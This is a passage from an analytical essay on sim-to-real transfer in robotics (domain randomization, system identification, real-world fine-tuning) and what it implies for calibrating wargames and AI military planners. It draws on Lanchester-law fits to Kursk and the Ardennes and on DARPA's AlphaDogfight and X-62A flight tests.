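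The guarantee assumes that the real system lies within the simulated set and that D is finite, which means the policy can recover from any mistake in a limited time. Chen and colleagues prove that without the second assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. If the parameters vary continuously, so that there are infinitely many simulators, they also assume that simulators close to the real system give the policy similar scores. The limit is then useful only if random draws land near the real system often enough. Finally, they assume that training finds the best policy on average, which no practical method can guarantee.

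OpenAI's hand did not meet these conditions. In 2018 every simulated version had rigid fingertips, unlike the real hand, and the hand could not pick up a dropped block. It still worked fairly well, so a system can sometimes succeed without the assumptions that the guarantee requires. One likely reason is that a missing effect can resemble something the simulator does vary. The extra grip of a soft fingertip, for example, may be much like higher friction to the policy. Similarly, a naval plan that could withstand far more accurate bombing might have held up better against kamikaze attacks, even though no game had included them.

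The assumption about recovery fits war very badly. A policy can learn how heavy a block is by nudging it, but a commander who learns how good the enemy's submarines are by losing the fleet cannot use that knowledge in the same war. Signposts are most useful when they can be observed early and with little loss.

### When to stop training

An engineer also has to decide how many simulators are enough. Muratore and colleagues developed a method for this called SPOTA, which estimates the optimality gap. This gap is the difference between the best average score any policy could get across the simulator's versions and the current policy's average score.

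SPOTA trains a candidate policy on one random set of simulators. It then makes several copies, trains each one further on a fresh set, and compares it with the original on that set. If the copies do much better, the candidate was too closely fitted to its own simulators. SPOTA calculates a cautious upper estimate of the difference and starts again with more simulators if the estimate is above a chosen limit. Otherwise, it stops.

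A planning staff could do this without training software. One team writes a plan using 20 scenarios. Five other teams each receive the plan and 20 new scenarios, and may revise it. If the revised plans score an average of 15 points higher than the original in the new scenarios, the original depended too much on the first 20. If they score only 1 point higher, more scenarios of the same kind will improve the plan little.

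Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that SPOTA assumes the simulated versions cover the real system, and that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine. The teams in the example would have the same problem because they would all use one rulebook.

### Testing plans across many futures

Policy analysts were using a similar idea before OpenAI trained its hand. In the early 1990s Steven Bankes of RAND described exploratory modelling, a method for problems where nobody can build a model good enough to make predictions. The analyst runs a model many times under different assumptions and studies all the results together. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed this into Robust Decision Making, which they set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

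The analyst takes a proposed plan, runs it through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and looks for the conditions that the failures have in common. The planners then revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. A common measure is regret:

regret = (best score any of the plans gets in that future) − (this plan's score in that future)

This is close to the loss that Chen and colleagues define, except that one imagined future replaces reality. Domain randomization usually averages all the results, whereas Robust Decision Making keeps them separate so that people can see where a plan fails. It also does not require people to agree beforehand on how likely each future is.

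In *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American west* (2010), Lempert and Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency that serves an area east of Los Angeles. They tested the agency's existing long-term plan against many futures that differed in climate and other conditions. The plan became very expensive when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater.

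They then let the plan adapt, with the agency tracking supply and demand and investing more if it foresaw a shortage. Very high costs became much rarer across the simulated futures. The tracking gave the plan a signpost, which serves the same purpose as the robot hand's memory.

The analysts found this improvement in their model, not in the agency's real costs. RAND has also applied the method to deciding which munitions to buy. But signposts are less reliable in war because an enemy, unlike a drought, may try to mislead planners.

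In the two-port example, a fixed plan that split the defenders scored 6 wherever the enemy landed. A plan with a signpost might instead hold them inland until scouts report where the fleet is heading, scoring 8 if the report is right and 0 if it is wrong. It beats the split defence only if the reports are right more than 75 per cent of the time, and an enemy who knows this will try to make them wrong. In 1944 the Allies convinced German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais, and strong German forces stayed there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. Every plan that relies on signposts will score too high in a wargame where the enemy never bluffs.

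### Exploits that every version shares

Varying the scenarios can also make the choice of plan worse. Plan A still defends the northern port and plan B the southern one, and each scores 10 if the enemy lands there and 0 if not. Plan C now uses submarines to attack the invasion fleet at sea, instead of splitting the defence. A mistake in the rules makes submarines impossible to detect, so plan C scores 9 in every version of the game. In reality, plan C is worth 2, while A and B are worth 5 each.

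When the plans are scored on one sampled version, plan C always loses, because either A or B scores 10. With two versions, C wins half the time, because A and B each average 5 when the versions differ. With four, A or B beats C only if all four landings are at the same port, so C wins 87.5 per cent of the time.

| Sampled versions | Chance that C wins | Average winning score | Simulation optimization bias | Average real worth of the winner | Sim-to-real gap |
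|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 50% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 9.125 | 0.125 | 2.375 | 6.75 |
| Very many | almost 100% | 9 | almost 0 | 2 | 7 |

As the number of versions grows, the bias almost disappears, as expected from the theory, but the chosen plan gets worse and the gap widens. Varying the landing place puts A and B at a disadvantage because they depend on it, while C depends on a rule that stays the same. Domain randomization removes exploits that depend on whatever it varies, which makes the remaining exploits more likely to be chosen.

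SPOTA would not detect the error. If plan C were the candidate and the other teams had four fresh scenarios each, their plans would beat it by an average of 0.125 points, and SPOTA would rate C as close to the best possible plan. A search for futures in which C fails would find none, because C's regret is never more than 1, while the regret of A and B can reach 10.

The remedy is to vary the rules as well as the numbers. Suppose that in a quarter of the versions a different rule lets escorts detect submarines, reducing C's score to 2. C's average falls only to 7.25, still above 5, so an analyst who compared only averages would still choose it. C would lose its lead only if the corrected rule applied in more than 57 per cent of the versions. An analyst who kept the results separate would notice much sooner that the plan fails whenever the submarine rule changes, and would know which rule to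 investigate. This is an advantage of Robust Decision Making over plain averaging, but someone first has to suspect the rule and write an alternative.

### Ranges that are too wide

One drawback of varying the simulator widely is longer training. OpenAI's simulated hand needed about 3 years of experience to learn to turn the block without variation, and about 100 years to do equally well with it. Akkaya and colleagues also found that policies trained on wide ranges from the beginning learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew gradually. They suspect that with wide enough ranges a policy would never learn, because it would succeed too rarely to learn from its successes.

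Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. Muratore and colleagues compared SPOTA with a method that focuses on the worst cases, and that method gave up some performance under normal conditions to do better under difficult ones, such as low friction. Zeng and colleagues gave their search a bonus for variety and found that a moderate bonus worked best, as a moderate temperature setting did in the Doom experiment. Success was 74.1 per cent with the smallest of the four bonuses they tried, 78.2 per cent with the second smallest, 76.8 per cent with the third and 72.3 per cent with the largest.

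How training time is divided within a range also matters. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated spacecraft to land with engines of different strengths. A policy trained evenly across the range failed when the engine was weak, but one trained only with weak engines did well with all of them. They built a method that looks for versions to train on in which a policy behaves most differently from normal, and it produced more consistent results on real robots too. A planning staff could similarly spend most of its games on scenarios that are hard but winnable, since scenarios in which every plan loses don't help it choose between plans.

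In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) used a program to adjust the ranges until the trained policy performed as well as possible in the target environment. For two walking and hopping robots, performance improved by 80 and 102 per cent on average. The target was a second simulator, which the program could use without limit. Strategists have no target they can test against in this way, so they have to set their ranges by judgement.

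Those judgements can decide which plan wins. Suppose the planners at the two ports add a third scenario, an airborne landing at the capital. The split defence scores 6 against either sea landing and 0 against the airborne one. Keeping everyone at the capital scores 4 against either sea landing and 10 against the airborne one. If all three scenarios count equally, the capital defence wins with an average of 6, against 4 for the split defence. But if the enemy has no transport aircraft, choosing the capital defence gives up 2 points against either sea landing to guard against an airborne landing that cannot happen.

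In this example, the staff gave an airborne landing a one in three chance by putting it on a list of three, though nobody had claimed it was that likely. An analyst using Robust Decision Making could instead work out the probability at which the better plan changes, which here is one in six. Intelligence officers may not know the exact probability of an airborne landing, but they can usually say whether it is above or below one in six.

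## The ANYmal quadruped: fitting the simulator to measurements

Domain randomization prepares a policy for many possible worlds. System identification tries to find the actual one. Engineers record how the real machine moves and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recording. Usually they search for the parameter values θ that minimize

Σ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ; θ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

Here sₜ is the robot's state at step t, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and aₜ is the command it received. The simulator predicts the next state, f(sₜ, aₜ; θ), and sₜ₊₁ is the state the real robot reached. The sum covers every recorded step. Military analysts fit combat equations to records of old battles in a similar way, but with much less data.

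### Learning how the motors respond

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained policies in simulation that made it walk, run and get up after a fall (*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, 2019).

Textbook physics describes ANYmal's rigid legs well, but its 12 joints were harder to simulate. In each joint, a motor drives the leg through a spring. The force a command produces also depends on friction, delays in several layers of software, and a controller inside the joint whose internal state nobody can measure directly. Earlier researchers had written equations for this kind of joint, with nearly 100 parameters to measure or take from data sheets.

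Hwangbo and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict the torque, or turning force, that a joint will produce. Its inputs are the joint's speed and the difference between its commanded and actual positions, each measured now and at two moments in the previous fiftieth of a second. To collect examples, the researchers made the robot move its feet in waves of varying size and frequency while they pushed it about. Less than four minutes of this produced over a million examples, because they recorded each of the 12 identical joints 400 times a second. The recordings had to cover a wide range of frequencies, or the simulated robot vibrated unnaturally.

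The network's average error was 0.74 newton metres on recordings kept out of training, compared with 3.55 for a model in which motors carry out commands instantly. When the robot later moved under its trained policies, the network's error rose about 30 per cent to 0.97, presumably because the policies produced movements that were less common in the recordings.

The researchers put the network into an otherwise ordinary simulator and trained policies on a desktop computer. The real robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, against 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2. It followed changing speed commands with an average error of 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best existing controller. It also got up from all nine awkward positions the researchers placed it in.

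The researchers trained two more policies in the same way but with different models of the motors. One model assumed that the motors responded instantly, and the other used equations that the researchers had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling.

Hwangbo and colleagues also used some randomization. The design files left out cables and electronics, so they expected errors of up to 20 per cent in their estimates of the body's weight distribution. To allow for this, they trained on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and centres of gravity. The two policies that fell were trained with the same variation, but it did not make up for a bad model of the motors.

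### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Engineers can also keep a simulator as it is and learn a correction to its predictions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Swift, a drone that raced human champions round a 75-metre lap with seven gates.

The researchers first trained a policy in simulation and flew it for about 50 seconds on the real track, while cameras around the track recorded the drone's exact position. They used this data to make two corrections to the simulator. One imitates the drone's partly random errors in estimating its position. The other adjusts the simulated acceleration by the average difference between real and simulated acceleration at the five recorded moments most like the present one. They then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, without randomizing the drone's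 physics.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time by half a second. In separate tests with realistic errors added to a simulator, a policy trained with randomization could not finish a lap, while the corrected one could. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift's training had used real data. Giving the rival methods the same data on position errors improved them, but only Swift finished reliably.

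The corrections applied to one drone on one track, and a change in lighting could have made its vision system fail. They were based on fifty seconds of flight, which provided a lot of data about air and cameras but none about opponents. Swift did not take its opponent into account when flying. Four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the other drone, and it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

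For a humanoid robot, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, learned to correct the commands instead of the resulting motion. In their corrected simulator, the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ + Δ(sₜ, aₜ))

where Δ is the learned correction. Suppose the simulated motors are too strong, so the simulated robot can jump and the real one can't. Training makes Δ weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot fails as well. The researchers then retrain the policy in the corrected simulator and run it on the real robot without Δ.

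They compared this with ordinary system identification by using one simulator to imitate another. They replayed recorded commands for one second and measured how far the robot's body ended up from its recorded position:

| Method | Average error after one second |
|---|---|
| No correction | 80.8 mm |
| Fitted parameters | 77.6 mm |
| Learned correction to the motion | 68.1 mm |
| Learned correction to the commands | 37.9 mm |

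The fitted parameters were the robot's centre of mass, its body mass and the stiffness and damping of its joints. Fitting them removed only 4 per cent of the error, so most of it must have been structural error rather than error in these parameters. Correcting the motion directly, as Swift did, also worked less well for a humanoid, because small mistakes built up.

On the real robot, the command correction produced useful but modest gains on two movements. It cut the average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a basketball player's celebration that was not in the correction's training data.

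Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recordings, and two robots broke during data collection because their motors overheated. Gao and colleagues settled for correcting only the ankles, which required 100.

### When several settings fit the same recording

A simulator can match a recording perfectly and still have the wrong parameters. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, illustrate this with an object's mass and its damping, the resistance that grows with speed. The force needed to move the object is

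F = ma + cv

where m is mass, a acceleration, c damping and v speed. Suppose that throughout the recording the acceleration happened to be twice the speed. Then F = (2m + c)v, and the recording reveals only the value of 2m + c. If that value is 4, a mass of 1 with a damping of 2 fits exactly, and so does a mass of 1.5 with a damping of 1. The two versions disagree as soon as the object moves at a steady speed, when the first needs twice as much force as the second.

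The engineer needs to record a different motion, because more recordings of the same kind would not help. A start from rest mainly reveals the mass, and steady movement reveals the damping. Shin and colleagues wrote a program that searches for motions in which each parameter has an effect that no combination of the others can reproduce. In simulated tests on several robots, its parameter estimates had about 40 per cent less error than those of the best earlier method.

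Learned models also need varied data. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, adapted a two-legged robot to a load of up to 80 per cent of its own weight and to an oiled floor. They recorded the robot under several different policies, because a model trained on one policy's movements makes plausible but wrong predictions about others. Their model has several prediction networks. Where their predictions differ, there was probably little training data, and training can steer the policy away from those situations.

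### The dispute over randomization

Engineers who can measure a robot may not need to randomize its physics in simulation. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the four-legged Laikago robot without randomization, and the policies worked on the hardware immediately. Earlier researchers had failed to do this with the Laikago.

Xie and colleagues attributed the difference to two design choices. They gave the policy an estimate of the body's speed and used soft motor settings, which let a leg give way when it hits the ground unexpectedly. When they reversed either choice, the real robot failed with or without randomization. They concluded that randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings.

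Randomization could also make policies worse. A policy that worked well without randomization reached 1.1 metres per second, while an otherwise similar policy trained with it reached 0.9. Some randomized policies could carry less extra weight than their counterparts, even though their training had varied the weight. Randomizing a single well-chosen quantity did help. Training with varying command delays raised the delay a policy could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds.

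The robot hand described earlier barely worked without randomization, but that result is compatible with the one from Xie and colleagues. The hand's researchers knew their model was wrong in several ways, while Xie and colleagues had an accurate model of a simpler machine and only needed it to walk and trot. They expect faster movements, such as jumping, to be harder to transfer.

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports measuring first and randomizing what is left:

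- **For measurement.** In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a simulated robot with default motor settings fell over while the real one walked. With fitted settings, the simulated robot walked too. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that heavy randomization can do worse than mild.
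- **For randomization.** Dai and colleagues point out that fitting parameters cannot fix a simulator with the wrong structure, however much data the engineer collects. The robot hand tested by Zeng and colleagues also did better with well-chosen ranges.
- **For both together.** *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) combines randomization of 5 to 20 per cent with a motor network like ANYmal's, and reports serious trouble transferring policies before the network was in place. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), researchers measured the joints of their own robot arm and hand, then used wide ranges for the weight and friction of the objects it would pick up.

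The split in *AdaDexTrack* between measuring some values and varying others suits an armed force well. A navy can measure how fast its own ships load, as engineers measure their own robot. It knows much less about the enemy's ships, so it has to try a range of values for them.

Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, used results from the real robot to set the ranges. Their method, BayRn, picks an average and a spread for each parameter, trains a policy in simulators whose parameters are drawn accordingly, and runs the policy on the real robot. It then fits a statistical model of how the real score depends on the averages and spreads, and uses that model to choose which to try next. The researchers used BayRn to train policies that swing up a pendulum and catch a ball in a cup.

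BayRn tunes the simulator using only the real score, without checking whether the simulator moves like the robot. It may therefore settle on a false value that happens to produce good policies, such as too much friction that compensates for a missing delay. That is harmless if the engineer wants only the policy, but it would be a problem in a wargame, where a staff might read the tuned settings as facts about the enemy. The statistical model also needs real scores from about five to ten policies to be useful. No country could get that many from wars, though a brigade perhaps could from exercises.

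### Fitting combat equations to Kursk and the Ardennes

The closest military equivalent of system identification is fitting the Lanchester equations to battle records. The version given earlier is the square law, which has two main alternatives. In this table, ρ and β are constants to fit, and B and R are the sizes of the Blue and Red forces.

| Law | Blue's losses per day | Red's losses per day | Usual interpretation |
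|---|---|---|---|
| Square | ρR | βB | Each soldier aims at a visible enemy |
| Linear | ρRB | βBR | Soldiers fire into an area, so more targets mean more hits |
| Logarithmic | ρB | βR | Losses depend on a side's own size |

Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used a general form that contains all three:

Blue's losses = ρ × Rᵖ × Bᑫ

Red's losses = β × Bᵖ × Rᑫ

Setting p = 1 and q = 0 gives the square law, setting p = q = 1 gives the linear law, and setting p = 0 and q = 1 gives the logarithmic law. A fifth constant accounts for which side is attacking. Fitting the model requires daily figures from both armies, which Bracken describes as very rare.

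Two campaigns of the Second World War have such records, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. Analysts had less data before these databases existed. According to Stymfal (2022), a US naval officer who studied the question at the Naval Postgraduate School, the square law became the default for large modern battles after a 1954 study fitted it to one battle, Iwo Jima.

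Analysts disagree about which Lanchester law fits the Ardennes campaign. Bracken fitted ten days of it and favoured the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. His results pointed to the logarithmic law. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (2005) uses the square law with extra variables for tactics and for when the battle turned.

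Lucas and Turkes (2004) explain the disagreement in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. Many versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, and none fits very well, so small differences in method can decide which ranks first.

A common measure of fit is R². It is 1 if the equation predicts every day's losses exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each day. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, collect the results of Lucas and Turkes and of Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*:

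| Data | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons combined | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, soldiers and weapons combined | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only units that were fighting | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, divided into four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

The third row shows the value of better measurement. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, had already found that the equations fit much better when analysts count only the troops in action. Adjusting the weight of a tank relative to a gun or a soldier barely improved the fit, which suggests that analysts can learn little from the battle about the relative worth of those weapons.

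The score of about 0.8 in the last row isn't a success for Lanchester. Lucas and Dinges divided the battle into phases by what the Germans were doing, such as attacking prepared defences or withdrawing. They then tried a model that ignored the size of both armies and predicted the average loss for each phase. It scored about the same, so troop numbers added almost nothing to the prediction once the kind of fighting was known.

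### Equal fits and opposite advice

Lucas and Turkes conclude that the choice of law does not matter, because each gives about the same result with the right constants. That conclusion is reasonable for reproducing the battles they studied, but wrong for an adviser that proposes something new.

Suppose the records cover days on which both sides had about 1,000 troops and each lost 50. All three laws fit exactly, with constants of 0.05 for the square and logarithmic laws and 0.00005 for the linear one. An AI planner then simulates Blue sending 2,000 troops.

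| Law | Blue's losses | Red's losses | Red losses for each Blue loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Linear | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

Under the square law, massing troops doubles the enemy's losses without increasing Blue's, while under the logarithmic law it doubles only Blue's losses. A planner trained on either wargame would learn a confident preference for or against massing, even though both wargames would have passed the same historical test. This is the same problem as with mass and damping, except that nobody can rerun the battle with different numbers.

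The dispute over Kursk shows how hard it is to choose between the laws. Pincombe and colleagues found that the ratio of Soviet to German losses rose with the ratio of Soviet to German troops, with a correlation of 0.70. The logarithmic law predicts this, and the square law predicts the opposite. But it is odd for an army's losses to depend on its own size and not on the enemy's. An earlier analyst suggested that commanders send more troops where they expect a harder fight, so the losses they expect determine how many troops they send. Pincombe and colleagues agree that commanders do this but doubt that it explains the result, because it could produce a false logarithmic law only if the other two laws actually applied, and they find no sign of either.

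If the earlier analyst was right, the consequences for AI advice are serious, because the fitted equation would describe how German and Soviet commanders chose their numbers and would stop holding once a planner chose them by another rule.

Pincombe and colleagues also multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day by the number of Soviet troops, and the product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. For most of the battle, the amount fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, so counting soldiers may be a poor way to measure shooting. This finding is tentative because it rests on only about two weeks of daily figures, but it resembles the ANYmal result, where the gain came from measuring the right part of the machine.

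A wargame designer could use Dai and colleagues' method and keep all three laws. If a plan wins under one law and loses under another, the records cannot support it, and the staff should mark it as a gamble. Even if a plan wins under all three, the laws could share a mistake.

### What an analyst can and cannot measure

Few battles have records good enough for fitting, and analysts have not made full use of those that do. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations* lists six databases as the best for testing combat models. According to the institute, which helped build the Kursk database, analysts have used that database to test the Lanchester equations, which failed, but never to validate a combat model. Newer work such as *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) separates the effects of tanks and artillery. This is more realistic but requires estimating more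 constants from the same two weeks of data.

The war in Ukraine may eventually provide newer data. Fitting needs daily strengths and losses from both sides, which governments at war keep secret. The Kursk database draws on German and Russian archives and dates from 1996, 53 years after the battle. Drone videos could help sooner with narrower questions, such as how often a certain drone hits a moving truck. But units have more reason to publish hits than misses, so a hit rate based on published videos would probably be too high.

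A model that fit the war in Ukraine perfectly might still not describe a war over Taiwan, where most of the fighting would be at sea and in the air. Lucas and Turkes found that no law with constant coefficients fit very well even within a single battle.

Some parts of a wargame are much easier to calibrate than total losses, because an armed force can test them separately, as Hwangbo and colleagues tested the joints:

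| Part of the wargame | Possible measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Time units on marches and river crossings | Nobody is shooting at them |
| Supply | Record what ports, railways and trucks deliver in exercises | The enemy is not attacking the routes |
| Weapon effects | Fire at targets on a test range | The targets do not hide, jam or shoot back |
| Losses in a whole battle | Fit equations to past campaigns | Several laws fit equally well |
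| Political resolve | No agreed measure | Each war gives one outcome with many possible causes |
| Alliance behaviour | No agreed measure | Allies' promises may not predict what they do |

The measurements in the first three rows will usually be too optimistic, and analysts can allow for that with ranges. The ANYmal team had the same problem on a small scale when the motor network's error rose by 30 per cent on the robot's own movements. War would increase some of these errors by far more, but the quantities have units, and two analysts using the same instruments would agree on them.

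Resolve is harder to measure. Suppose an enemy once surrendered after a 60-day blockade, having lost 20 per cent of its force. A wargame would fit that war whether its rule was that the enemy gives up after losing 20 per cent of its force or after 60 days without imports. But the first rule favours a quick and bloody attack, and the second favours waiting. An engineer would test the losses and the blockade separately, whereas a historian can only look for other wars in which one occurred without the other, and those wars also differed in leaders, allies and what was at stake.

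Until there is a better measure of resolve, the designer has to vary it over a wide range and report the level at which the advice changes. This becomes more urgent after the designer calibrates movement, supply and weapons, because the easiest remaining way to get a high score may be a plan that relies on the simulated enemy giving up too soon.

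## The X-62A fighter: correcting a policy with real flights

In real-world fine-tuning, engineers run a simulation-trained policy on the real machine and adjust the policy, rather than the simulator, based on the results. DARPA's AI fighter pilots went through this process, starting in a simulated contest in 2020 and flying a real jet by the end of 2022.

### Five wins in simulation

For the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams trained AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 in dogfights, close-range battles between fighter aircraft. Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, won the final in August 2020. Its agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none. The organizers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), attributes Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. The agent often won as the two aircraft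 first passed each other.

The simulated gun fired no bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's runner-up agent, explain the rule. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the line along which its nose pointed. The damage per second at a distance of d feet was

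(3000 − d) / 2500

so a shot from 500 feet did twice as much damage as one from 1,750 feet. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise.

Attacks from the front depended heavily on this perfect information. At 1,000 feet, one degree is about 17 feet, so if a sensor had placed the opponent 20 feet to one side, an agent that aimed perfectly at the reported position would have done no damage. It would also have had little time to correct its aim. Two jets flying towards each other at 500 miles per hour each cross the whole firing range in 1.7 seconds, while a pilot attacking from behind has longer. The organizers tried to show Banger the same information in a virtual-reality headset, but a person cannot read a display as precisely as a program reads numbers.

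Heron's tactics also broke pilots' training rules. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organization, the agent flew straight at its opponents and sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally may not face each other directly or come within 500 feet. The rules exist partly for safety, which would matter less in a war. But a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the wreckage. The simulated fight ended as soon as one aircraft had taken enough damage, so the winner never faced that risk. This structural error made close attacks look safer than they are.

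The scoring encouraged risk as well. Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News that the agent would take a shot if it estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill. That makes sense in a contest that counts wins, but a pilot who kept accepting those odds would survive five passes only about 3 times in 100, if one of the two aircraft went down in every pass. More accurate physics would not correct this, because the contest put no extra value on the pilot's survival.

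Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0, and it too fired head-on. The two agents were trained separately but in the same simulator, so their arriving at the same tactic is weak evidence that it would work in a real aircraft. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that the winning agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web (2020), though he did not identify one.

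Pope and colleagues found that moving an agent to a different type of graphics processor turned some of its wins into losses. The agent's outputs changed by only about one part in a million, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently, but it acted 50 times a second, so the differences built up. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

### What the flights corrected

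The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, four developers flew their agents on it against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. One of the developers was Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. In September 2023, the X-62A flew its first dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot.

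Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Some of the changes may have added functions, so the total does not measure how wrong the simulator was. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other while closing at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

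Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by the developer, describes one of the corrections. On early flights, pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, which made the engagements difficult to fly. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Such a rule might halve the permitted speed each time the distance halves. Engineers added the limit to training, and Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no figures.

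Shield AI's performance targets might not have revealed the fault, because an agent could meet them and still approach too fast. Before live flight, an agent had to win more than 90 per cent of the simulated fights it began with an advantage and die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began at a disadvantage.

The correction needed very little real experience because the 21 flights only had to show the pilots what was wrong. The pilots turned what they saw into a rule, and the agents learned to follow it in simulation, where they practised in millions of dogfights a day. This works when an expert can recognize a fault and its cause from a few examples.

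### What the flights left idealized

In the 2023 dogfights, both aircraft carried pods that sent their position and movement over a data link, so the AI received the F-16's data directly. A real enemy would not broadcast this information. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme after Javorsek, said in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* that the data was somewhat noisier than in a simulator. It was still far better than an aircraft's own sensors could provide in a turning fight, because a radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead. The Air Force has not said who won, for reasons of national security, so nobody outside the programme can calculate the sim-to-real gap.

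A later project, Have Remy, tested missile evasion. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to fly the agents on the X-62A in autumn 2025, and the company announced the tests in February 2026. Aerospace America, an industry magazine, reports that Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified simulators with randomized conditions. The best moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or separate planned trials within the flights.

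The missile existed only in software. In some scenarios no aircraft could have escaped it, and the participants stressed that they were testing whether the agents would behave in the air as they had in simulation, which they judged the agents did. The aircraft mostly rolled and pulled or weaved, as expected. Once, however, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away to go left, and the crew floated out of their seats.

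The flight showed that the aircraft could perform this manoeuvre, but not that it would defeat a real missile. If the simulated missile turned too slowly, that error could make the manoeuvre succeed in both training and flight. The pilots did not recognize some of the agents' moves as traditional missile evasion, but, as with AlphaGo's strange move, unfamiliarity does not show whether the moves were exploits or discoveries.

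Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate the observed behaviour in simulation and send corrected software to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist (2026) says it is unclear whether the team repeated the cycle of training and flying or went through it only once.

In April 2026 the X-62A performed a simpler task without the data link. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using an onboard infrared sensor. An intercept brings the aircraft into position against a target, which is easier than following an opponent through a close turning fight. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, because a policy that fails that often has roughly a one in twenty chance of succeeding 27 times in a row.

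| Test | Aircraft | Opponent | How the AI located it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated | Simulated F-16 | Exact values from the simulator |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Real | Real F-16 | Data link from the F-16 |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Real | Simulated missile | Simulated warning |
| Intercepts, 2026 | Real | Real T-38 | Infrared sensor |

No test in the table involved live fire or an enemy trying to survive. A flight can reveal errors only in the parts of the simulation that it replaces with real ones. The same limit would apply to a field exercise in which real battalions follow an AI's plan but umpires decide who counts as shot.

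### A robot that learned on hardware

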